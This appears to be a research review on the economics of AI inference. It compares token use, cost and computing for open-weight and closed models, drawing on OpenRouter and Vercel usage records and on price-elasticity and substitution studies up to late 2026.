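A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run if it writes many more tokens. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) tested ten models on 152 unusual programming tasks that required inspecting or editing the weights of a small language model. With its reasoning mode on, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B wrote 234,000 output tokens per run, about ten times as many as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. At list prices, a run cost 83 cents with the Qwen model and 61 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. The Qwen model also scored much lower, at 7.5 out of 100 compared with 51 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

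Qwen3.8-27B generated ten times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol but did not necessarily use ten times the computing. If all 27 billion of its parameters are active for each token, its output took about 13 quadrillion operations per run. GPT-6.1 Sol would have needed the same number if it had 270 billion active parameters. OpenAI does not publish that figure, so GPT-6.1 Sol may have used more computing or less. Comparing prices does not settle the question, because OpenAI's price includes an unknown margin.

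The result also doesn't generalize well to other open-weight models. In the same benchmark, a run cost 6 cents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18 cents with MiniMax-M2.7, compared with $4.41 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The other open-weight models scored even lower than Qwen3.8-27B, so a low cost per run didn't mean a low cost per solved task. Each model attempted each task only once. The closed models used their developers' own coding tools, which automatically shorten long conversations, while the open-weight models used a plain chat connection.

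Other studies found smaller differences in the same direction. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested models on the same text sorting, matching and retrieval tasks. Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.6, generated 22 to 26 million reasoning tokens each. Google's closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated 14 million and 9 million. The open-weight models used about 1.5 to 3 times as many, though both closed models came from one developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's run cost nearly three times as much as Flash's, despite using fewer reasoning tokens.

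Each model family divides text into tokens differently, so a token is not a fixed unit. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B split the same requests into about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The Qwen model also wrote longer answers, and each request cost 29 percent more despite its lower list price. A difference in token totals between two models partly reflects how they divide text.

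Much of the variation comes from settings rather than the choice of model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran a Qwen model with 4 billion weights twice, changing only whether it reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 53 to 77 percent and its average use from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens, so each correct answer took about three times as many tokens. When Moreira and Lumburovska switched off Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning, they saw a tenfold difference, with its output falling to 23,000 tokens and its score to 4.1.

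Closed models also produce long reasoning. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of the cost across runs with reasoning switched on. On one science test, raising GPT-5.5 from its "high" to its "extra high" setting increased that share from 77 to 86 percent. In the study, higher settings often improved accuracy only slightly.

A single multiplier would therefore be misleading for comparing open-weight and closed models. A company that replaces a closed model with an open-weight one may use fewer operations per token but more per task, and changing a setting can reverse the result. Token counts from benchmarks also probably overstate how much reasoning an ordinary request involves, for both kinds of model, because benchmarks tend to use hard questions and generous length limits. vLLM's developers warn that when K3 scores badly in a test, the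 usual reason is that the limit cut off its answer. In everyday use, many requests are easy, companies set limits to control their bills, and people stop a model that takes too long.

### Small models on personal devices

Some requests don't need a data center. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models small enough to run on a powerful personal computer, using about a million requests. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning questions. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3 percent successfully, up from 23.2 percent for the best model of this kind in 2023.

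Choosing the most suitable small model for each request raised the figure to 88.7 percent. This is an upper bound, because the researchers chose after seeing which models had succeeded. Users don't know that in advance, and few keep 20 models on a laptop. Even reaching 71.3 percent requires a machine with a lot of memory, such as an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes.

The definition of success was also lenient for chat. A small model succeeded if another AI model judged its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model. Success rates ranged from more than 93 percent in creative fields and the humanities to about 60 percent in architecture and engineering. The main test covered single questions, not long agent sessions, which use far more tokens. The share of requests that personal devices could handle is therefore probably much larger than the share of data-center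 computing they could replace.

Running a request on a personal computer can use more electricity than running it in a data center. When each machine handled one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as Apple's M4 Max chip running the same model. Data centers can also process requests in batches, and a batch of 64 gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as a single request. If the two advantages multiply, the same model would use roughly 18 to 46 times as much electricity per correct answer on a personal computer as in a data center running batches of that size.

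The researchers nevertheless calculated large savings from using both personal computers and a data center. They simulated a day with 80 million requests, in which software sent easy requests to four small models on Apple computers and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data center. If the software chose correctly 80 percent of the time, energy use fell by 64 percent compared with sending everything to the large model. The saving came from using smaller models, and a data center could save more by running them in large batches. The simulation therefore supports using small models more than it supports using personal devices. It also counted only the energy used by the AI chips, not by cooling or the rest of the computer.

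The simulated data center also ran an open-weight model. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can meter the chips that run Gemini or Claude, so no equivalent test shows whether closed models use more electricity per answer than open-weight models.

For data-center planners, where computing happens matters more than the total amount. When a request moves from a closed model to an open-weight model on a laptop, all of its computing leaves the data center, even if the laptop uses more electricity to answer it. Laptop requests that nobody would have sent to a data center add nothing to its load. Small open-weight models could therefore reduce demand for data centers while increasing total AI use. The size of this effect so far is hard to measure because laptop software does not normally report its traffic. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* makes this point about OpenRouter's records, in which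 small models appear to be losing ground. In those records, a user who moves from OpenRouter to a laptop looks the same as one who has stopped using the model.

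## Usage records: how much open-weight models are used, and by whom

Companies that pass customers' requests to AI models have to count tokens to bill for them, and two of these companies, OpenRouter and Vercel, publish their counts. OpenRouter posts its traffic weekly and publishes longer studies each year. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has published a monthly index of the traffic through its AI Gateway since May 2026. Customers of both companies can choose an open-weight or a closed model for each request, so the records show how much they used each kind.

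### OpenRouter's traffic in 2025

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, concentrating on the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers came from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They used metadata, such as the model, provider and number of tokens, and never saw the text of requests. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on labels that OpenRouter's software gave to about 0.25 percent of requests after reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

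Open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The Chinese models' share of weekly traffic rose from a low of 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. It averaged 13 percent over the year, about the same as the share of open-weight models from other countries. Use jumped after releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and stayed higher after the first weeks, which the researchers took as a sign of production use rather than trials. The open-weight share was 78 percent a year later, although the researchers had concluded that it had settled at an equilibrium of roughly 30 percent.

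Role-play accounted for 52 percent of the use of open-weight models and programming for 15 to 20 percent, according to a summary of the study by Empirical Economics of AI. The role-play label covers games, fictional dialogue and adult material. Closed developers restrict some of that material, so part of this use might not have existed without open weights, though the labels are too coarse to show how much. Programming was growing much faster across the platform as a whole, from 11 percent of all tokens to more than 50 percent during 2025, Dataconomy reports.

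*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares the prices and token use of open and closed models on OpenRouter. Closed models handled 80 percent of tokens in an average month, cost about six times as much per token, and accounted for more than 95 percent of revenue. The revenue share is consistent with the other two figures, since 80 tokens at six times the price bring in 480 units of revenue and the other 20 tokens bring in 20, which gives closed models 96 percent of the total.

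Nagle and Yue were puzzled that customers often paid for a closed model when an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Moving all of that use to the better open-weight model would have cut the average price by more than 70 percent. The cost of switching, trust in a familiar brand or reluctance to use foreign models could explain the choice, but Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons with their data. They acknowledge that customers may also have valued qualities that benchmarks do not measure.

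Demirer and colleagues built a third record from OpenRouter's public pages and archived copies of them. In their series, the open-weight share rose from about 25 percent to about 45 percent by August 2025 and then fell back to about 25 percent. They describe the share in their introduction as "consistently below 30%", which does not match the August peak. OpenRouter's own figure for the first week of December 2025 is 31 percent.

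Published estimates of open-weight models' share of usage on one platform, over roughly one year, range from 20 to 45 percent. Much of the difference arises because the studies cover different months. The rest may come from which models the researchers could see and how they classified them.

### The reversal in 2026

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests for the twelve months to November 2026, 25 times as many tokens as in the previous year. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the week of December 1, 2025, to 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. By mid-April 2026, Chinese developers of open-weight models already had more than half of the tokens among the nine largest vendors, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026).

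Closed models' traffic on OpenRouter grew between those two weeks even though their share fell. OpenRouter's total rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens a week. Closed models went from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion, a 15-fold increase, and open-weight models went from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion, a more than 100-fold increase. With the total growing this fast, closed models could have lost share whether open-weight models took a great deal of their work or very little.

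OpenRouter attributes the growth first to AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. It sorts customers' access keys by usage patterns, such as how often tools are used and how quickly one request follows another. Keys with agent-like patterns accounted for 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026, although they accounted for only 21 percent of requests. Agent requests are long because an agent usually sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. In October, the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request.

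The second cause OpenRouter gives is that open-weight models became good enough for this work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. With that lag, the agent work that only a few closed models could do at the start of 2026 would have been possible for open-weight models by the summer.

DeepSeek accounts for much of the reversal. Zhang (2026) gives more of OpenRouter's figures in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet ifanr. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens had dropped to 17 percent in March, when MiniMax, another Chinese company, overtook it. In late April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash, a very cheap model, and followed it with several updates. By November it had 65 percent of open-weight tokens, or about half of all tokens on OpenRouter. Seven Chinese developers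 together supplied 83 percent of the year's open-weight tokens. Meta's Llama models, which once had a third, had less than 0.1 percent.

Spending changed much less, and closed models still account for nearly three quarters of customer spending on OpenRouter. The exception is programming, where Anthropic's share of spending fell from 76 percent in January to 39 percent in November. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek together had 34 percent in November, up from 4 percent a year earlier.

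### Vercel's gateway

Vercel's customers are mostly companies that build AI into their own products, and they moved to open-weight models later. In April 2026, open-weight models processed 11 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. By June they processed 29 percent, but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Anthropic's models accounted for 32 percent of tokens and 61 percent of spending in June.

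Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6 percent. DeepSeek handled a quarter of all tokens but contributed almost nothing to that rise. More than 90 percent of the rise came from Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name), whose new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. For August, Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) puts the open-weight share at 56 percent of tokens and 14 percent of spending. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the open-weight share of tokens in Vercel's index had passed 70 percent for the first time.

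| Platform | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Average month, Nagle and Yue | 20% | under 5% |
| OpenRouter | Week of December 1, 2025 | 31% | not available |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel | Index reported in October 2026 | over 70% | not available |
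| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 78% (last full week) | just over 25% |

The two platforms count differently, so the table shows the direction of change more reliably than the gap between the platforms. In the June and July figures, Vercel counted as open-weight only the tokens that four Chinese developers served themselves. It left out tokens from American inference providers running copies of DeepSeek's model, so the true open-weight share of tokens was higher than the published one. Vercel also calculates spending from published list prices, so its figures exclude any discounts that large customers negotiate.

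Vercel's records include more detail about customers than OpenRouter's. Roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, so a minority of companies produced the 29 percent share. DeepSeek's gains in July came mainly from consumer products such as personal assistants, where its share of tokens more than tripled in a month while Google's fell by more than half. Consumer applications accounted for 43 percent of all the gateway's tokens in June but 26 percent of spending, while business applications accounted for 46 percent of tokens and 60 percent of spending.

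Companies kept paying for closed models for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Anthropic received at least 72 percent of June spending on coding agents, on back-office agents and on app-generation tools. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of coding tokens, but Anthropic received more than 80 percent of coding spending. Vercel concludes that customers first decide what quality a task requires and then look for the cheapest model that meets it.

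### How much of the market the platforms cover

Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1 percent of the inference market. Their other figures suggest a smaller share of spending, 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The savings they calculate imply that customers spent about $180 million through OpenRouter in 2025, and their three estimates of the whole market range from $35 billion to $60 billion.

OpenRouter looks larger when measured in tokens. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) wrote in *State of AI*, a post announcing the 100-trillion-token study, that OpenRouter had processed more than a trillion tokens every day in the previous week, while OpenAI's service for developers averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. OpenRouter's count is uncertain, because its later report gives 5.4 trillion tokens for the week of December 1, or less than 0.8 trillion a day. The two publications probably count the platform's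 tokens differently. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put the platform at 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens in February 2026. OpenRouter's traffic has grown many times over since then, and its share may have changed.

A much larger volume of open-weight use goes directly through inference providers. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one provider, Fireworks, announced in November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customized by customers. OpenRouter's total for all models was about 36 trillion a day later that month. Nagle and Yue excluded customized models and chatbots from their study, so Fireworks now serves more tokens in one excluded category than the entire platform they studied. Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day. The 40 trillion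 figure comes from a company promoting its services, and Lambert calls all current measures of open-weight adoption "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to open-weight models on a large scale, but Lambert has not seen either company report that use separately from closed models.

The gateways also attract customers who switch models easily. Vercel found that three quarters of the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July moved at least a tenth of their use to different models within the month. Demirer and colleagues, who also had data on companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most firms that used several sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one. A cheap new model will therefore gain share on a gateway sooner than among companies that buy from a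 single supplier.

Dataconomy reports that developer tools inflated MiniMax M2.5's token count on OpenRouter by offering free use of the model. Free tokens still require computing, but free use isn't evidence that anyone would have paid for the work. OpenRouter's ranking also changes so fast that any monthly share is soon out of date. In November 2026, 84 percent of its tokens went to models less than three months old.

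Gateway records leave out subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as companies that buy directly from closed developers, which makes the open-weight share look too high. They also leave out customized models at providers such as Fireworks, DeepSeek's own chatbot, and models that companies host themselves, which makes the share look too low. Nobody has measured the omitted use well enough to say which error is larger, so platform records are more useful for tracking changes among price-conscious developers than for estimating worldwide use of open-weight models.

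Usage records show little about where the computing takes place. Aubakirova and colleagues assigned customers to countries by billing address and found that more than half of use came from outside the United States. But a customer in Germany can send a request to a Chinese model running on chips in the United States. Fifty inference providers serve DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter. To learn which power grid carries the load, a planner would need each provider's traffic by data center, which OpenRouter does not publish.

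### Downloads, derivatives and companies that host their own models

Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use open-weight models. Self-hosting begins with a download, usually from Hugging Face, but small models make up most of the site's downloads. Automated software tests may download the same small model thousands of times without doing any useful work with it. A provider needs to download Kimi K3 only once to serve it to all of its customers, so a single download can lead to a quadrillion tokens of use.

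Counts of derived models have the same weakness. Qwen has more than 151,000 derivatives, which shows that many people find it convenient to adapt. But a derivative may never receive a request after its developer uploads it, and most models on Alibaba's own cloud service receive hardly any. Popularity on one platform is also a poor guide to use elsewhere. Llama is now hardly used on OpenRouter, yet He and colleagues could still buy access to Llama 3.3 70B from 11 providers in 2026, and companies that installed a Llama model years ago may still be running it.

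According to Demirer and colleagues, research on how firms use AI has relied almost entirely on surveys. Surveys can count companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and so don't appear in platform records. But one of those companies may be testing a model on a single machine while another uses it to answer every customer. Without token counts or hours of chip use, the number of adopters is a poor measure of computing demand. Vercel's figure of one in eight enterprise customers has the same limitation, and it covers only companies that had already chosen a gateway.

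According to Zhang, accounts that require providers to keep no copy of their data made up 22 percent of spending on OpenRouter in 2026, up from 9 percent the year before. This is an indirect sign of how many customers have a privacy reason to self-host, though these customers accepted a provider's promise not to keep their data. Some demand that might have gone to private servers has evidently gone to shared ones, which need fewer chips for the same work.

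### Why tokens, spending and computing give different answers

In October and November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 33 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used for writing software, and Claude Opus 5.5 handled 3.5 percent. Customers paid about 2 cents per million tokens for the DeepSeek model and 59 cents for Opus. Opus accounted for 27 percent of the spending, so DeepSeek's share was probably about 9 percent. Anthropic does not publish how much computing Opus needs per token, so it is unclear which model used more computing in total. The totals would be equal if Opus needed about nine times as much per token as the DeepSeek model.

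Tokens also differ in price. Servers store their work on input in a cache and reuse it when the input repeats. The share of agents' input tokens that came from a cache rose from 55 percent in late 2025 to 91 percent in November 2026, and reached 99 percent at DeepSeek. At OpenRouter's average prices, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. In November, agents used 94 input tokens for each output token, so cached tokens made up about 90 percent of their tokens but less than half of their cost. At the late-2025 cache rate, the same traffic would have cost more than twice as much.

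The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell 84 percent between early January and late November. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, OpenRouter attributes 33 percentage points of that fall to caching, 28 to the move towards open-weight models, 16 to the larger share of input tokens and only about 3 to lower launch prices for new models. Prices follow computing only loosely, but a cached token takes much less computing than a new one, so the computing behind OpenRouter's traffic has probably grown far more slowly than its token count.

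Spending has the opposite bias, because it includes profit. Suppose that providers sell open-weight models at cost and that closed developers earn the 73 percent median margin given in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Of every $100 that customers spend on OpenRouter, about $25 goes to open-weight models, and all of it would pay for computing. Only about $20 of the $75 spent on closed models would do so. Open-weight models would then account for roughly 55 percent of the cost of computing on the platform, compared with 78 percent of tokens and 25 percent of spending. If closed developers' margin were 50 percent instead, the open-weight share of computing costs would be 40 percent.

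Use can also appear to grow by one measure but not by another. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 39 percent in the latest four-week comparison to mid-November, while spending hardly changed. The number of chips needed to serve those tokens depends on how many came from a cache and which models produced the rest.

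## Price and entry studies: new use or use moved from other models

Open-weight and closed models both gained tokens on OpenRouter in 2026, so the totals cannot show how much of the open-weight use was new. Economists have tried to find out by studying price changes and new releases. They can compare a model's sales after a price cut with those of models whose price stayed the same, and check whether people use older models less when a new one arrives. Nearly all of this work relies on OpenRouter, because few other companies publish both prices and use for many models.

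### Providers that sell the same model

Better models tend to cost more, so an expensive model may sell more tokens than a cheap one even though its price deters some customers. This makes the effect of price hard to measure. Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing providers of the same open-weight model. The weights are identical, so if a provider sells more after cutting its price, the price cut is the likely reason.

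For each provider i, model m and day t, they related the number of tokens sold, Q, to the price of an input token, P:

log Q(i,m,t) = β × log P(i,m,t) + controls + γ(m,t) + δ(i,m) + error

The controls are the provider's speed, the delay before its first output token and the longest input it accepts. The coefficient β is the percentage change in tokens associated with a one percent higher price, so a β of −1.11 means an elasticity of 1.11. The fixed effects γ and δ are separate constants for each model on each day and for each provider's version of each model. They remove the effect of everything that stays the same within those groups. The researchers ran three versions of the equation on the same 32,539 observations.

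| What the fixed effects hold constant | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The day | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| The day and the model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each day, and each provider's usual sales of that model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The first version still compares good models with bad ones, and its estimate is half as large as the others. The second compares providers of the same model, but a cheap provider might also be more reliable. The third uses only changes in a provider's price relative to its rivals on the same day, so the researchers prefer it. Its standard error implies a range of about 0.7 to 1.5 for the elasticity, so the true value could be above or below one. Some of the response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a provider partly by price when the customer has not picked one.

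The elasticity for AI as a whole must be smaller. Suppose ten providers each sell a billion tokens a day of the same model, and one cuts its price by 10 percent. At an elasticity of 1.11, it sells about 110 million more tokens a day, but all of them could come from the other nine providers. If all ten cut their prices together, customers have no reason to change provider, so any extra tokens must be new use or come from other models. If every model becomes cheaper, the extra tokens can only be new use. The third version of the equation cannot detect new use, because its fixed effects remove any change in a model's total sales from one day to the next.

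Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, since a market-wide elasticity well below 1.11 would probably be below one, but they do not rule it out over longer periods. A company may need months to decide whether to use AI for a task, so it may ignore a price change this week but respond to several years of falling prices. Their conclusion applies only to price cuts that come from efficiency, not to cuts in a developer's margin.

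Demirer and colleagues called these estimates "preliminary" in the abstract of their 2025 working paper. The abstract of the version they published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 covers supply, prices, turnover and differences between models but doesn't mention elasticities or the Jevons paradox. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes another finding from the article, that firms used falling prices to move to more capable models as well as to save money. The median benchmark score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The available models also improved that year, so lower prices may explain only part of the move. If the more capable models need more computing per token, cheaper AI can raise total computing even when the number of tokens stays the same.

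### Comparisons between different models

Aubakirova and colleagues compared the prices and use of different models on OpenRouter. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which would be an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They concluded that demand is fairly insensitive to price overall, though they saw some signs of a Jevons effect. Because the comparison is between models, it does not measure how use changes when a model's price falls. More expensive models are often better or better known, which keeps their sales up. Demirer and colleagues' first estimate has the same weakness, and it doubled once they compared like with like.

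Zhang and colleagues reduced the bias by accounting for each model's benchmark results, speed and developer. Across 261 model versions, they found an elasticity of about 0.7. Customers may still value qualities that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, so the true figure is probably higher. The researchers therefore studied how customers responded when developers of closed models changed their list prices. Half of the adjustment took about five and a half weeks. After allowing for this delay, they estimated the full response at 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49.

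The researchers also estimated elasticity from developers' profit margins. A seller with an elasticity below one could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and still take in more money, so a seller that maximizes profit should never stay below one. A margin of 73 percent implies an elasticity of about 1.4, or 1.9 if the developer allows for customers who move between its own models. The researchers measured that margin on open-weight models by comparing the developer's price with that of the cheapest outside provider. They could not observe the margins of closed developers. The calculation also assumes that developers try to maximize profit now, but many may be keeping prices low to attract customers.

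All these estimates describe how customers choose among models. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring new use by testing whether customers send longer requests to cheaper models, but their two methods gave opposite results. The average request from coding agents grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price of a given level of capability fell. Agents also became able to do longer jobs in those months, so the growth cannot be attributed to price alone.

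### How easily customers move between open-weight and closed models

If an open-weight model takes most of its customers from other open-weight models, it displaces little use of closed ones. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at New York University, estimates how easily customers move between open-weight and closed models. It covers 53 models over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026.

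Prices of individual models hardly moved in that time, so Lisk combined each developer's models into up to three products, which he called flagship, balanced and value. The average price of such a product changes when the developer adds a model or when customers shift between the models in it. These averages varied enough for his analysis, but some of the variation reflects customers' choices rather than sellers' decisions. To correct for this, he used only the price differences he could predict from the number and quality of competing products. The correction works if competitors affect a product's sales only through its price and its position within its group.

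The average elasticity was 0.78. When one product became 10 percent cheaper, the other products in its group lost about 1.3 percent of their tokens on average, while products in the other group lost less than 0.1 percent. The loss within the group was about 15 times as large as the loss in the other group, with a range of 10 to 49. This fits Nagle and Yue's finding that many customers stayed with a closed model even when a cheaper open-weight model scored higher.

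Lisk's coefficients imply a smaller elasticity when more models become cheaper together. It is 0.78 for a single product, about 0.19 if all open-weight models become cheaper at once, and about 0.11 if every model on OpenRouter does. The last two figures come from his model's formula, because he never observed such a general price cut. His equation also removes any growth that all models share in a given week.

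The same coefficients imply that if an open-weight product with 6 percent of OpenRouter's tokens became slightly cheaper, about 75 percent of its added tokens would come from other open-weight models, 11 percent from closed models and 14 percent from outside the platform. The split between the last two depends on the assumed size of the total market. Nobody knows its true size, so Lisk set it at twice OpenRouter's traffic. A smaller assumed market raised the average elasticity from 0.78 to 1.10, and a market three times OpenRouter's traffic gave impossible results. Tokens from outside the platform include those of customers who had been buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so not all of the 14 percent is new use.

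The data in Lisk's thesis end just before open-weight models overtook closed ones on OpenRouter. The thesis measured responses to modest price changes when open-weight models handled about a fifth of the tokens. Later open-weight models that could do long agent tasks changed what customers could buy as well as what they paid, and may have drawn far more use away from closed models than Lisk's estimates suggest.

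### What happened to older models when new ones arrived

Most of the fall in AI prices comes from new models. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 percent a year, while the prices of existing models stay roughly the same. Studies of price changes in existing models therefore miss the main way AI becomes cheaper. An open-weight release is one example of a new model entering the market.

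Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some releases on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users while others took use from existing models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues extended the work to six releases. For each, they tracked the daily tokens of the new model and the five most popular existing models for 20 days before and after the launch.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of the older model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, and the release had little effect on use of other companies' models. Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7 in a similar way, although many customers kept using 3.7.

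By contrast, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in the same month as Claude 3.7, OpenRouter's total traffic grew roughly in line with the new model's use, and no rival lost much. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, won a very large share within a week of its release in August 2025, while the leading coding models kept growing at their earlier pace. Demirer and colleagues concluded that Grok Code Fast 1 enlarged the market. The effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear, because two rivals stopped growing as it gained customers, but they did not stop suddenly at its launch. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* counts it among the releases that displaced little use of other models, and suggests that high switching costs may explain why older models keep their users.

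The cheap models in this group seem to have added more new use than the expensive ones. This may suggest that cheap open-weight models do the same, but all six releases were closed models. For its one open-weight case, DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the study tracked the share of firms using each model, which cannot show how many tokens were new. xAI also subsidized Grok Code Fast 1, which the popular coding tool Roo Code offered free. Some of its tokens may therefore have been for work that nobody would have paid for. Others may have come from programmers who had used a different service and came to OpenRouter for the free model.

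A comparison of the 20 days before and after a launch is also reliable only if nothing else important happened in those weeks. Zhang and colleagues show that this is rarely true. Over its life, a leading model faced between 48 and 74 releases of rival models that were about as good or better. An existing model's share of revenue typically fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after such a release, compared with about 21 percent in the few four-week periods without one. A change in the weeks around a launch is therefore weak evidence of that launch's effect.

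The researchers instead tracked which models gained the share that older ones lost. They used models at least six months old with unchanged prices as a fixed reference point, assuming that customers' opinion of these models no longer changed. Newer models from rival developers accounted for about four fifths of the share that a typical leading model lost in its first year, while price cuts on older models accounted for almost none.

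This is compatible with the finding that many new models displaced little, because Zhang and colleagues measured shares and Demirer and colleagues measured tokens. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a leading model's first year, so a model could lose nine tenths of its share and still earn about as much as before. The median model's revenue fell by only 8 percent. Its share fell more because new business went to other models than because existing customers left.

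How much of that business was new depends on what the customers would have done without the newer models. The newer models diverted use if those customers would have come anyway and used the older model, and added new use if they came because a newer model was cheaper or better. Shares and revenue would be the same in either case.

### OpenAI's discounts of July and August 2026

Large price cuts on existing models are rare, but OpenAI made two in the summer of 2026. It had launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9: Sol (the strongest), Terra (the middle version) and Luna (the cheapest). From July 27 to August 14, customers on OpenRouter paid half price for Terra and Luna. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra, which brought the combined discounts on OpenRouter to 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra.

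OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the list-price cuts to more efficient operation. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. Open-weight models may therefore have indirectly caused part of the cuts, though neither account shows how large a part.

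OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discounts with use in the 19 days before them.

| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million input tokens before July 30 | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| Price on OpenRouter from July 30 to August 14 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Daily tokens, as a multiple of earlier use | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| Approximate spending, as a multiple of earlier spending | 2.2 | 1.4 |
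| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which tokens rose divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. It is about 1.9 for Terra (log 5.6 ÷ log 2.5) and about 1.1 for Luna (log 13.8 ÷ log 10). Both figures are slightly too low, because the discount was only 50 percent for the first three days.

Sol is a useful comparison because it launched on the same day as Terra and Luna but stayed at full price at first. Its use rose by only 11 percent, so general growth explains little of the increase in Terra and Luna use. When Sol got its own 50 percent discount on August 17, its use jumped immediately.

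Usage after the Terra and Luna discounts ended is harder to explain by price. The models' price on OpenRouter doubled on August 15, yet over the next six days customers used 1.38 times as many tokens per day as during the discounts. The models were only about five weeks old, and large customers were probably still building them into their products. More than 100,000 customers had used the two models during the discounts, and about a third of them did so again in those six days. The discounts may have brought in customers who would have come later anyway. If so, the elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1 overstate the lasting effect of price.

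The two elasticities apply only to single closed models, although OpenRouter linked the surge to the Jevons paradox. Terra and Luna together had 0.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens before the discounts, so almost all their potential users were using other models. Their share then rose by 7.1 percentage points, to 7.8 percent. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points, about three quarters of that gain, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9.

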